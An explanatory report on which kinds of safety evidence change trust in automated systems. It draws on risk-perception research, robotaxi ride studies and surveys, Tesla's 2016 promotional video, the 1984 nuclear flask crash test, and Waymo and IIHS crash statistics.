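# Which kinds of safety evidence change public and regulator trust in automated systems

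## Trust, trustworthiness and the weight of evidence

Automated systems now do work that used to need a person's constant attention. They steer cars, fly aircraft, read medical scans and write software. Most of the people who depend on them cannot inspect them. A passenger in a robotaxi (a taxi that carries passengers with no human driver) has no way to audit its software, and the regulator who licenses the taxi works largely from what the company hands over. Both have to go by evidence that somebody else produced, and it mostly comes in five kinds:

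- A live demonstration is a test or ride that people watch or take part in.
- A statistical record counts the harm over a known amount of use, usually next to a human or older benchmark.
- Third-party certification is a judgement by a body other than the developer that the system meets a stated standard.
- Expert assurance is a statement by scientists, engineers or officials that the system is safe.
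- Incident handling is what an operator does and discloses once an accident, near miss or discovered fault becomes known outside the organisation.

Safety evidence has an evidential weight, which is how much it should change a careful person's belief, and a persuasive effect, which is how much it does change people's trust or behaviour. There is no particular reason to expect the two to match. For example, a smooth ride may reassure a passenger even though it is very weak evidence of safety, and a table of crash rates may be strong evidence but change nobody's mind.

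### Trust, trustworthiness, calibration and acceptance

Trust is willingness to rely on a system, or on those who run it, when failure could hurt you and you cannot check everything yourself. A system or institution is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, whatever people believe about it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on how lay users react when they learn an AI model's limits, treats trust as a state of the user's mind and trustworthiness as a set of properties of the system, such as competence and reliability.

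The two come apart in both directions. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review by university researchers and staff of the carmaker BMW, points to fatal crashes that the US road-safety agency and the Dutch Safety Board linked to drivers' excessive trust in driving automation. Vaccines went the other way. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, asked 75 Americans to judge thirty activities and technologies, repeating a study from 1978. Vaccines had become safer and more effective in the meantime, yet people now dreaded them more and thought their risks less well understood. (Both samples were small, so the shift is a rough estimate, and dread is not quite the same thing as distrust.)

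Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual trustworthiness. The term comes from the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See. It is a different goal from high trust, because it sometimes requires trusting a system less. For example, a driver is right to trust a car less, and get ready to take the wheel, when the car is nearing the limit of what it can handle. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes how too much trust exposes people to preventable harm, while too little deprives them of the benefits of trustworthy systems.

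*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts every car from a familiar brand and happens to get into a safe one has the right level of trust only by luck, because they would also have trusted an unsafe car from a familiar brand.

Whether overtrust or undertrust matters more depends on the system. Driver assistance requires constant human supervision, so overtrust can be fatal. A robotaxi passenger has nothing to supervise, and *Trust in automated vehicles* treats undertrust and underuse as the main concern, though a less serious one than overtrust in driver assistance. That seems right for a passenger already in a well-tested taxi, but less so for a city deciding whether to license the fleet, because the city can also overtrust it.

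Acceptance is willingness to use a technology or to allow its use, and it can change without a change in trust. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, handguns had the highest perceived risk of all thirty items (a score of 77, on a scale where the least risky item gets 10), but respondents on average judged that level of risk about acceptable. Motor vehicles scored only 50, yet the same respondents wanted them roughly eight times safer. Conversely, a voter may think robotaxis are perfectly safe and still oppose them to protect taxi drivers' jobs. Acceptance also does not settle whether it is right to impose a risk. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* argues that studies of acceptance can miss morally important features of a technology, particularly where its risks cross borders or fall on later generations.

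### Shared values and past performance

People who cannot check a system often judge whoever vouches for it instead. In their Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model, the risk psychologists Earle and Siegrist distinguish two ways of doing this. Trust, in their narrower sense, rests on a judgement that the other party shares one's values and intentions, while confidence rests on past performance or other evidence that things will go as expected. A traveller may trust a consumer group because it seems to be on her side, and have confidence in an airline she dislikes because its planes arrive safely. Either can make her willing to cooperate, for instance by taking advice or buying a ticket.

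*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report from the European Food Safety Authority, stresses that value-based trust has a causal effect on confidence, and that people often develop this trust in bodies they deal with only indirectly, such as regulators. If so, a good safety record will probably persuade people less when they already think its publisher cares only about money.

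Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested the distinction experimentally. They asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and taking cocaine. For each activity, the students saw advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. The advisers' figures scattered around the true value, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent for one adviser and 20 per cent for the other. In sixteen practice rounds, the students saw the true figure after each guess, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate. They then completed sixteen rounds without feedback.

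The researchers also varied whether each adviser seemed to share the student's values. Before the task, students agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". They then read that one adviser had given the same five answers and the other had given the opposite answers.

Accuracy and shared values each raised trust, and neither effect depended on the other. Students favoured the better adviser more strongly in their estimates than in their trust ratings. On a scale where 0.5 means equal trust in both advisers, the better adviser scored 0.58 to 0.61 based on how far students' estimates leaned towards that adviser's figures, and 0.55 to 0.57 based on their ratings.

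The researchers assigned values and accuracy independently, so an adviser's opinions about money or politics gave no information about whether the figures were right, yet shared values still persuaded the students. Whether shared values are also uninformative outside the laboratory is less clear, since a body that shares the public's priorities may be less likely to hide bad news. The students also made too little use of the advisers' track records. A statistician who knew the two error sizes would give the accurate adviser sixteen times the weight of the other, but the students' behaviour implies a ratio of about one and a half. They had only sixteen rounds to learn from, and most were about nineteen years old, so we should not assume the exact gap applies to the general public.

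The effect of trust on perceived risk also varies from case to case. In *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, the two conditions that appear to matter most are how morally important people find the issue and how much they think they know about it. Siegrist (2021) likewise concludes in *Trust and Risk Perception* that the importance of trust differs by hazard and by group.

The vocabulary is not standard. Renn and Levine, in *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication*, use "confidence" for trustworthiness experienced over time, and divide trust into perceived competence, objectivity, fairness, consistency and faith in the source's good will. They add that strength in one can make up for weakness in another, so a source with an obvious interest in the outcome can still earn trust by representing the other side fairly. A company reporting on its own product usually has such an interest.

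### Why death counts do not settle how risky something seems

Psychometric research on risk, which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues began in the 1970s, shows that most people do not judge risk by expected deaths, so a good statistical record may not be enough to reassure them. Researchers ask people to rate many hazards for overall risk, then to rate the same hazards on qualities such as newness, controllability and dread, and see which qualities go with high perceived risk. In the group's 1978 study, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated thirty activities and technologies on nine such qualities.

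In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic and colleagues compared such ratings with the best available estimates of yearly deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 items. Experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that they seemed to equate risk with yearly deaths. Lay people's ratings followed them only moderately. For the League members and a group of students, the researchers could predict perceived risk almost perfectly from four factors: dread, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and the raters' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

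Both lay groups ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the thirty items, while experts ranked it much lower. It scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every quality: involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. Nearly 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year turned out disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. A record of few deaths does little to reduce this fear, because people fear an accident that has not yet happened.

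Slovic's *The Psychology of risk* argues that lay people can estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but mean something broader by "risk". Part of what they add is a matter of values. For example, statistics cannot determine whether fifty deaths in one plane crash are worse than fifty deaths in fifty car crashes. Slovic suggests that this is why experts who recite risk statistics often change few minds.

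Many of the qualities go together, and researchers usually reduce them to two factors. "Dread risk" combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and gut-level fear. "Unknown risk" combines newness, delayed harm and poor understanding. There is strong evidence that dread makes a hazard seem riskier. The evidence is more mixed for unfamiliarity and lack of control, although the textbook summary includes all three.

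Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two factors in their 2013 data, which together explained about 60 per cent of the variation in perceived risk across the thirty items. Dread raised perceived risk, while the unknown factor lowered it by about the same amount, so better-understood hazards seemed more dangerous. This fits the top of the list, which included handguns, smoking, firefighting and police work, all dangers that people know well. With the other qualities held constant, however, newer hazards did seem riskier. So did more controllable ones, even though lack of control was clearly part of the dread factor. Thirty items are too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping qualities, so it is safest to treat control as part of dread and not to assume that familiarity generally calms people.

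Another problem is that these are patterns in averages. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate 24 hazards, including newer worries such as fake news. The two factors appeared again in the averaged ratings but got only modest support at the level of individuals. An inverse link between risk and benefit did appear strongly in individuals. A person who thought a technology useful tended to think it safe. The 1978 and 2013 studies had found no such link, but in those studies different people rated the risks and the benefits. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies the psychometric approach to AI, reports the same inverse pattern from research on several other technologies. A developer may therefore be able to make a product seem safer by making it more useful, without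 any new evidence about safety.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

The standard measure of evidential weight is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless for telling the two apart. Above 1 it favours "safe", and below 1 it favours "unsafe". To update a belief, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

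odds of "safe" after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a city knows that a new robotaxi fleet is one of two types. A safe fleet averages one serious crash per million miles, and an unsafe fleet averages one per 100,000. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*m*/1,000,000) for the safe fleet and e^(−*m*/100,000) for the unsafe fleet. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of e^(0.000009*m*).

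For a smooth ten-mile ride the ratio is about 1.00009. The unsafe fleet would also complete that ride without a serious crash 99.99 per cent of the time, so the ride hardly distinguishes the two. A crash is ten times as likely on any given mile if the fleet is unsafe, so one crash favours "unsafe" by a factor of 10. To cancel it, the fleet needs enough crash-free miles to bring e^(0.000009*m*) up to 10, which is about 256,000 miles, or some 25,600 smooth ten-mile rides. For somebody who starts out at fifty-fifty:

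| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the fleet is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One smooth 10-mile ride | 1.00009 | 50.002% |
| One crash, mileage ignored | 0.1 | 9% |
| 256,000 miles, no crash | 10 | 91% |
| One million miles, no crash | about 8,100 | 99.99% |
| One million miles, one crash | about 810 | 99.9% |

So people who react far more strongly to one crash than to one good ride are not necessarily irrational. This bears on Slovic's asymmetry principle, the claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create. But as the last row of the table shows, one crash in a million miles is what a safe fleet should produce, and it still favours "safe" by a factor of about 810. Anyone who hears about the crash but not the miles will conclude that the fleet is unsafe.

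The same reasoning applies to evidence that is not a count. Suppose an inspector passes 95 per cent of safe systems and 50 per cent of unsafe ones. A certificate from that inspector has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If the inspector passes only 5 per cent of unsafe systems, the ratio is 19, although the certificate looks the same. A statement from an official who would call the system safe whether or not it was has a ratio of 1, and so does a demonstration on a route that any fleet could manage. This reasoning is hard to apply in practice because nobody gives the public these percentages. Real systems also come in more than two types, and they change with each software update, so miles from an old version count for less.

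### How researchers measure changes in trust

The simplest way to measure how evidence affects trust is to compare people's trust ratings before and after they encounter it. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a road study in which fifteen drivers used adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead) on the same route ten times over two months. Their trust ratings rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Without a comparison group, such ratings can show when trust changes, but not how much of the change came from the car's behaviour and how much from drivers growing used to the questions or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Some of the added trust may also have been misplaced, because the drivers gradually forgot the limits of the system that they had read about but never encountered while driving.

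Experiments with randomised messages can test whether a message changes trust. Researchers randomly assign people to read, say, a crash statistic, an expert's statement or nothing relevant, and then compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in trust can be attributed to the message. But participants usually read one message with unusual care, answer within minutes and have nothing at stake. In ordinary life they would half-notice it among many others, and the effect might be gone in a week.

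Polls around an event avoid that weakness because they record how real people react to a real accident or announcement. But many things happen at once, so if confidence in nuclear power drops after an accident, a poll will seldom show whether the accident, the government's response or the tone of the coverage caused the drop. Surveys taken at a single time are weaker still. Most studies of trust and perceived risk are surveys, and Siegrist's review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, warns that they offer little information about causality. People may think a technology is safe because they trust its regulator, or they may trust the regulator because they already like the technology. The review calls for experiments to test the second possibility.

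Behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or riding in a robotaxi, is useful evidence because it takes effort or carries risk. It is also closer to what regulators and companies care about. But people vaccinate because an employer requires it, and skip it because the clinic is far away, so behaviour measures acceptance directly and trust only indirectly. The findings from the London students suggest that ratings can understate how much people respond to a good record, which is a reason to collect both ratings and behaviour. Asking people what evidence would convince them (their stated preference) is a third measure, which records their predictions of what would change their minds.

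None of these methods alone can show that trust is calibrated. To test calibration, researchers typically vary how trustworthy the system is and check whether people's reliance changes to match, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* explains. This is practical with a computer task, where the experimenter can make one adviser four times as error-prone as another. It is not possible with a nuclear plant or a vaccine, so for technologies already in use, researchers have to compare public trust with the available safety record, and the comparison is only as reliable as that record.

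## Live demonstrations and first-hand experience

People use "demonstration" to mean three different things. A personal ride lets someone experience the system, usually as a passenger. A staged performance shows an audience, often on film, what the system can do on a route and in conditions that the developer picked. In a public stress test, people watch the system face conditions that might make it fail. Any of these can raise trust, but they differ a lot in how well they distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one. One smooth ride, for example, is almost exactly as likely with an unsafe system as with a safe one.

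### What a first ride does to trust

The most direct evidence on robotaxis comes from *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues. In late 2023 they took thirty people in Guangzhou who had never been in an autonomous vehicle for a ride in a commercial driverless taxi run by Pony.ai. The trip covered about 15 kilometres of city streets in about 40 minutes. The riders answered six questions about trust before and after the ride, on a scale from 1 to 7, and their average score rose by 0.74 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13).

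A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no control group, so the ride may not account for all of it. Nothing went wrong on any of the trips, and two experimenters rode along, which may have reassured participants. Among the twenty participants with driving licences, the rise was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), possibly only because the group was smaller.

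The wording of the questions also changed. Before the ride, people rated a prediction, "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle", and afterwards they rated a report on one trip, "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle". Because that trip went well, someone could give the second statement a higher score without having changed their mind about autonomous vehicles in general.

Other ride studies had similar results for trust but less clear results for acceptance. In *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 300 students rode in a Level 3 car, which drives itself in some conditions and hands control back to a human in others. Afterwards the students trusted self-driving vehicles more and thought them more useful, but were no more inclined to use one. In a Guangzhou study, men became more willing to use and pay for robotaxis (up 0.69 points). Women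 showed no clear change, but the study included only ten women, too few to conclude much from that result.

Averages also hide differences between riders. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* that whether people changed their opinion after a successful ride depended on factors including age, income, commuting time and earlier experience of such vehicles. Small studies are poorly suited to detecting these differences. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021), in *Does a Test Ride Influence Attitude towards Autonomous Vehicles?*, used the same before-and-after design to measure fifteen attitudes in 27 people, a sample that will often miss any change smaller than about half a standard deviation.

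Pedestrians can also get first-hand experience of autonomous vehicles. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to spend twenty minutes walking back and forth over a crossing without traffic lights, in an area full of robotaxis. They report that trust rose, but the before-and-after difference was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.2). Trust rose more among people who said they felt at ease crossing in front of autonomous vehicles, and this association was statistically significant. However, participants answered that question after the twenty minutes, so it may partly be a second measure of the same change.

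People who described themselves as error-prone pedestrians, for instance because they cross without looking, trusted the robotaxis more. Chang and colleagues suggest that the cars always responded safely to such mistakes, which reinforced the impression that they were reliable. If so, these pedestrians learned something true about how those cars behaved that day. The experience may not be a good guide to later crossings, though, because no car failed during the experiment and nobody found out what happens when one does.

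### When experience lowers trust

Rides without failures were unlikely to reduce people's trust in the cars. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which the cars' limits did show. Level 2 cars steer and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The participants were 106 employees of the Dutch road authority who had never been in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about twenty minutes on a motorway, a rural road and city streets, and also rode as a passenger, in two of several models from Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo.

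Instead of asking about trust in general, the researchers described twelve situations and asked how far people trusted the car to handle each one without help, on a scale from 1 to 5. They asked before the drive, straight after it and two weeks later. Trust rose in two situations straight after the drive and fell in five:

| Situation | Before | After | Two weeks later | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
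| Keeping lane and distance in normal traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 | All could cope |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 | All could cope |
| Curve on the motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 | Sometimes left the lane on tight curves |
| Lane ends and the car must merge | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 | None could cope |
| Deer crosses the road | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 | None could detect animals |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 | Rain makes road markings harder to detect |
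| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 | Not stated |

For the first five rows, trust moved closer to what the cars could actually do, as calibration requires. We can't say whether lower trust in night driving was an improvement without knowing how well the cars drove in the dark. Most of the changes were still there two weeks later, but the scores for rain and ordinary lane-keeping had drifted back and no longer differed reliably from their starting levels.

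No driver encountered a deer, but most felt the car stray on a curve, and they may have generalised from that to other things it couldn't do. However, the day began with a presentation on partial automation, and an expert sat beside every driver explaining the car's functions, so instruction may have contributed as much to the drop in trust as driving did. Walker and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two. Separating them would be useful because a ride without an instructor is much cheaper to offer. In the adaptive cruise control study, drivers forgot the limits they had only read about, which suggests that people forget instruction when experience doesn't reinforce it.

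### Riders and non-riders in the 2026 surveys

National surveys find much bigger differences than the ride studies do, but they compare different people. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. Of those who had ridden in a driverless car, 40 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, against 5 per cent of those who had not. The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, which reached 8,567 adults that February and March, put the share who had ridden at 7 per cent. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report that 72 per cent of these riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of everyone else. (The percentages are higher than Pew's partly because they include people who were only "somewhat" comfortable.)

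Self-selection may explain at least part of this, because people who already feel comfortable with robotaxis are more likely to choose to ride in one. In the Heartbeat survey, 12.8 per cent of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden, and people with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely as those with only some college education. Younger, male and highly educated people were also the more comfortable groups overall. Batur and Pendyala come close to attributing the difference to riding itself when they write that nothing matters more than first-hand experience.

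Self-selection alone could produce the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders if people already comfortable riding alone were about eight times as likely as others to try a robotaxi. About 25 per cent of all respondents were comfortable riding alone. Suppose that 20 per cent of them had taken a ride, compared with 2.6 per cent of everyone else, and that riding changed nobody's mind. Then 7 per cent of the population would have ridden, and 72 per cent of riders and 21 per cent of non-riders would be comfortable, as in the survey. A ratio of eight is large but not absurd, since age alone produces a ratio of more than ten.

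I suspect both things are going on, because trust also rose in the ride studies, but the surveys don't show in what proportion. Adjusting for age and income would help only a little, because two people of the same age and income can still differ in how nervous they are. A much better test would be to offer free rides to a random half of a group who had never taken one, then survey everyone, including those who declined.

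Comparing places instead of individuals partly avoids self-selection, since most people don't choose their city for its robotaxis. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52 per cent of those living where Waymo (Alphabet's robotaxi company) operates thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 per cent elsewhere. But Waymo chooses its cities, and presumably prefers ones where people and politicians already favour robotaxis.

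About three-quarters of the Heartbeat respondents wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and the same share wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. Riders were as likely as non-riders to want both. So even if a pleasant ride makes people more comfortable, it may not persuade them that the cars don't need oversight.

### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. A man sat in the driver's seat with his hands off the wheel. According to the opening caption, he was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself.

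Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in 2022 about how the company had made its video of a car driving itself. The testimony was for a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2018, and Reuters reported it in January 2023. The car followed a route that Tesla had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, and human drivers had intervened during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking itself with nobody inside, it hit a fence in Tesla's car park. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build and did not show what a customer's car could do at the time.

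Reuters called the video "staged", which seems fair, though that doesn't mean the footage was fake. An unsafe system could have produced the same few minutes of film, given a mapped route and enough attempts, and the video didn't show how many attempts there had been. It was therefore almost no evidence that the system was safe for ordinary drivers on ordinary roads. It was somewhat better evidence that such a system was possible, which Elluswamy says is what it was meant to show, but the caption did not present it that way.

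How far the video changed anyone's trust is unknown. The Dutch drivers had initially trusted Level 2 cars too much. Walker and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that the media and manufacturers were partly to blame, and they cited the words "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars" on Tesla's website.

### The 1984 nuclear flask crash

On 17 July 1984, a 140-tonne locomotive pulling three carriages hit a nuclear fuel flask at about 100 miles per hour on a test track in Leicestershire. The flask was a 48-tonne steel box of the type that carried spent fuel by rail to the Sellafield reprocessing plant. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state body that ran the power stations of England and Wales, organised the crash. Its brochure and data pack for guests, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), describes the crash as "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise", although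 it would yield some data. MPs, trade unionists and councillors had told the Board that people were not taking in its safety record, which by then covered more than 7,000 journeys without a release of radioactivity.

The Board had relied mainly on scale-model tests to show that its flasks met international rules, and a Royal Commission had expressed surprise at this. According to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*, critics also asked whether full-size flasks would behave like the models, and the Board had resisted full-size tests because of the cost. It gave way in 1984. That March it dropped a full-size flask nine metres onto a solid anvil in public, and in July it used the same flask for the crash.

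The engineers laid the flask across the track with the edge of its lid facing the train. They filled it with water and steel bars in place of fuel, and pressurised it to 100 pounds per square inch (a normal journey ends with less than 3) so that a leak would show up as a loss of pressure. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) reports that the pressure fell from 0.69 to 0.688 megapascals, a change barely within the accuracy of the gauge. If the loss was real, about half a litre of water had escaped. Tso works for Arup, the firm that designed the test programme, so the account is not independent, but the measurements are specific and match what the Board had predicted.

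The crash was weaker evidence than it looked because its result was close to the prediction. Computer calculations had put the peak force on the flask at about half that of the nine-metre drop, and the measured force was about 40 per cent of it. An engineer who had accepted the drop test in March therefore learned very little from the crash in July. Someone who doubted that drop tests and models could represent a real train crash learned more, because the crash tested that directly.

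The crash demonstration did nothing to reassure people who were worried about other dangers, such as fire. Greenpeace UK's *Risks and Hazards Arising in the Transportation of Irradiated Fuel* (2006), a review written long afterwards, argues that the flasks are most vulnerable to a long, engulfing fire, especially in a tunnel. The international standard required a flask to survive thirty minutes at 800°C, but the review considers fires that burn for hours. A sceptic could also object that the Board had crashed a new flask of its latest design, which was still replacing an older one. The Board explained that it used a new flask because the workshops that fitted the instruments had no licence to handle radioactive material. However, a transport minister told Parliament, as recorded in Hansard (1988), its official record, that Sir Frank Layfield, who led a public inquiry into the Sizewell nuclear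 plant, thought nobody had effectively challenged the adequacy of the international tests.

More than 300 reporters and photographers attended the crash, and Tso and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of people saw it on television within a day. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, telling the cameras straight afterwards that if this did not convince people, nothing would. A member of the House of Lords asked the government whether it was sensible to spend £1.6 million on the crash (Hansard, 1984).

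It is unclear whether the test crash persuaded the public, because there seem to be no polls on the flasks from before and after it. A railway museum curator told Discover magazine that the Board's earlier demonstrations had left people unconvinced, but that is a recollection and does not cover the crash itself. In the nearest poll, which a peer cited in Hansard (1986), 70 per cent of people thought Sellafield unsafe in March 1986. That poll was about the plant, not the trains, and followed a run of well-publicised incidents there. At most, it suggests that any reassurance from the flask test did not spread to the rest of the industry.

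### When a demonstration is informative

A demonstration is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. The conditions therefore have to be hard, and they have to test the risk in question. A nuclear fuel flask surviving a train crash is no evidence that it would survive a fire, and an afternoon of driving in smooth traffic is very little evidence of how a robotaxi would behave around an ambulance in the rain.

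It also helps a great deal if someone other than the developer chooses the test conditions. A developer knows where its system is weak and can avoid those conditions, perhaps without quite meaning to. It can't do so if a regulator or critic chooses the route on the morning of the test. The Board's engineers chose their own crash and had predicted the result, although they chose it in response to what critics were asking for.

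Finally, a demonstration must be able to fail, and the audience must hear about it if it does. Suppose a safe system fails one hard scenario in a thousand, an unsafe one fails one in five, and the developer runs twenty. A safe system would pass all twenty 98 per cent of the time and an unsafe one about 1 per cent, so if observers see twenty passes, the likelihood ratio is about 85. If the developer releases only a film of the best run, the ratio is 1, because either system would almost certainly pass at least one of the twenty. The flask crash did well on this point. The Board announced the date, invited the press and could not have repeated the test, so a burst flask would have been on the evening news.

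Even a demonstration that meets all these conditions will reveal only fairly common faults. A robotaxi that fails one hard scenario in 10,000 would have a 99.8 per cent chance of passing all twenty in the demonstration. A fleet of them that met a thousand such scenarios a day would fail about once every ten days.

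## Statistical safety records

A fault that appears once in 10,000 hard scenarios will almost never show up in a demonstration, but it will show up in a long enough record of ordinary use. The rarer the harm, the longer the record must be. Traffic injuries are common enough that a large robotaxi fleet can gather useful evidence about them within months. Deaths are much rarer, even with people driving, so a fleet can run for years before anyone can conclude much about them.

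### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and we want to know whether its true death rate is below a benchmark of *R* deaths per mile. If the true rate were exactly *R*, the chance of driving that far without a death would be e^(−*Rn*), the same formula we used for crash-free driving in the imaginary safe and unsafe fleets.

To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *R*, we need a run so long that a fleet with rate *R* would manage it with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*Rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives:

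*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below the benchmark, the fleet has to drive about three times the benchmark's average distance per death without a death. The factor of three comes from −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were about seventy times as common (77 per 100 million miles), so by the same formula the cars would have to drive just under 4 million miles without one.

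Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the fleet is safer than human drivers. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have a 74 per cent chance of the same record, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the safer fleet is about 15. That is strong evidence, although someone who started out very sceptical could reasonably still have doubts.

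A self-driving fleet with no deaths must drive 275 million miles to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. One death raises that distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that test-driving before the cars went on sale could not, by itself, show that they were as safe as human drivers in this respect. If so, the best evidence about deaths will be available only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

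### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is nearly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's example, but some of Waymo's crashes were fatal. An opinion article in City Journal that favours robotaxis reports two fatal crashes in about 220 million miles, neither of which killed a Waymo passenger.

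Two fatal crashes over that distance is a rate of about 0.9 per 100 million miles. With so few crashes, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.3. The American average falls inside that range, so it is too early to say whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. (The comparison is also rough, because the average includes motorways and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.)

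The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The estimated reduction was 93 per cent for crashes that injured pedestrians, 86 per cent for those that injured cyclists, and 95 per cent for those that caused serious injury or death.

That last figure implies three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have less than one chance in a billion billion of doing so well, so luck is not a serious explanation. The estimate could still be wrong if the 58 is wrong or if some serious crashes are missing from the count. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms it, and marks it "unknown" until then. The count may therefore rise, but it would have to rise a great deal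 to change the conclusion.

To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers use police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from the counties where its cars operate. They leave out motorways, give more weight to the districts where the cars drive most, and count crashes regardless of fault. The methods come from peer-reviewed journal papers, and Waymo releases the data behind the results, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

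The cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and those 88 were almost half of all their injury crashes. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

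### The insurers' study

Waymo has an interest in its own results, so it helps that others have checked them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison with human drivers in July 2026. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the difficulty was deciding what to count. For most of the study period, 2021 to 2024, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, which hardly any human driver would report to the police.

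The researchers first removed duplicate reports and incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or involved no real crash. That left 736 crashes. They then judged which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met this standard.

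Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rate at 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, and single-vehicle crashes 85 per cent less frequent.

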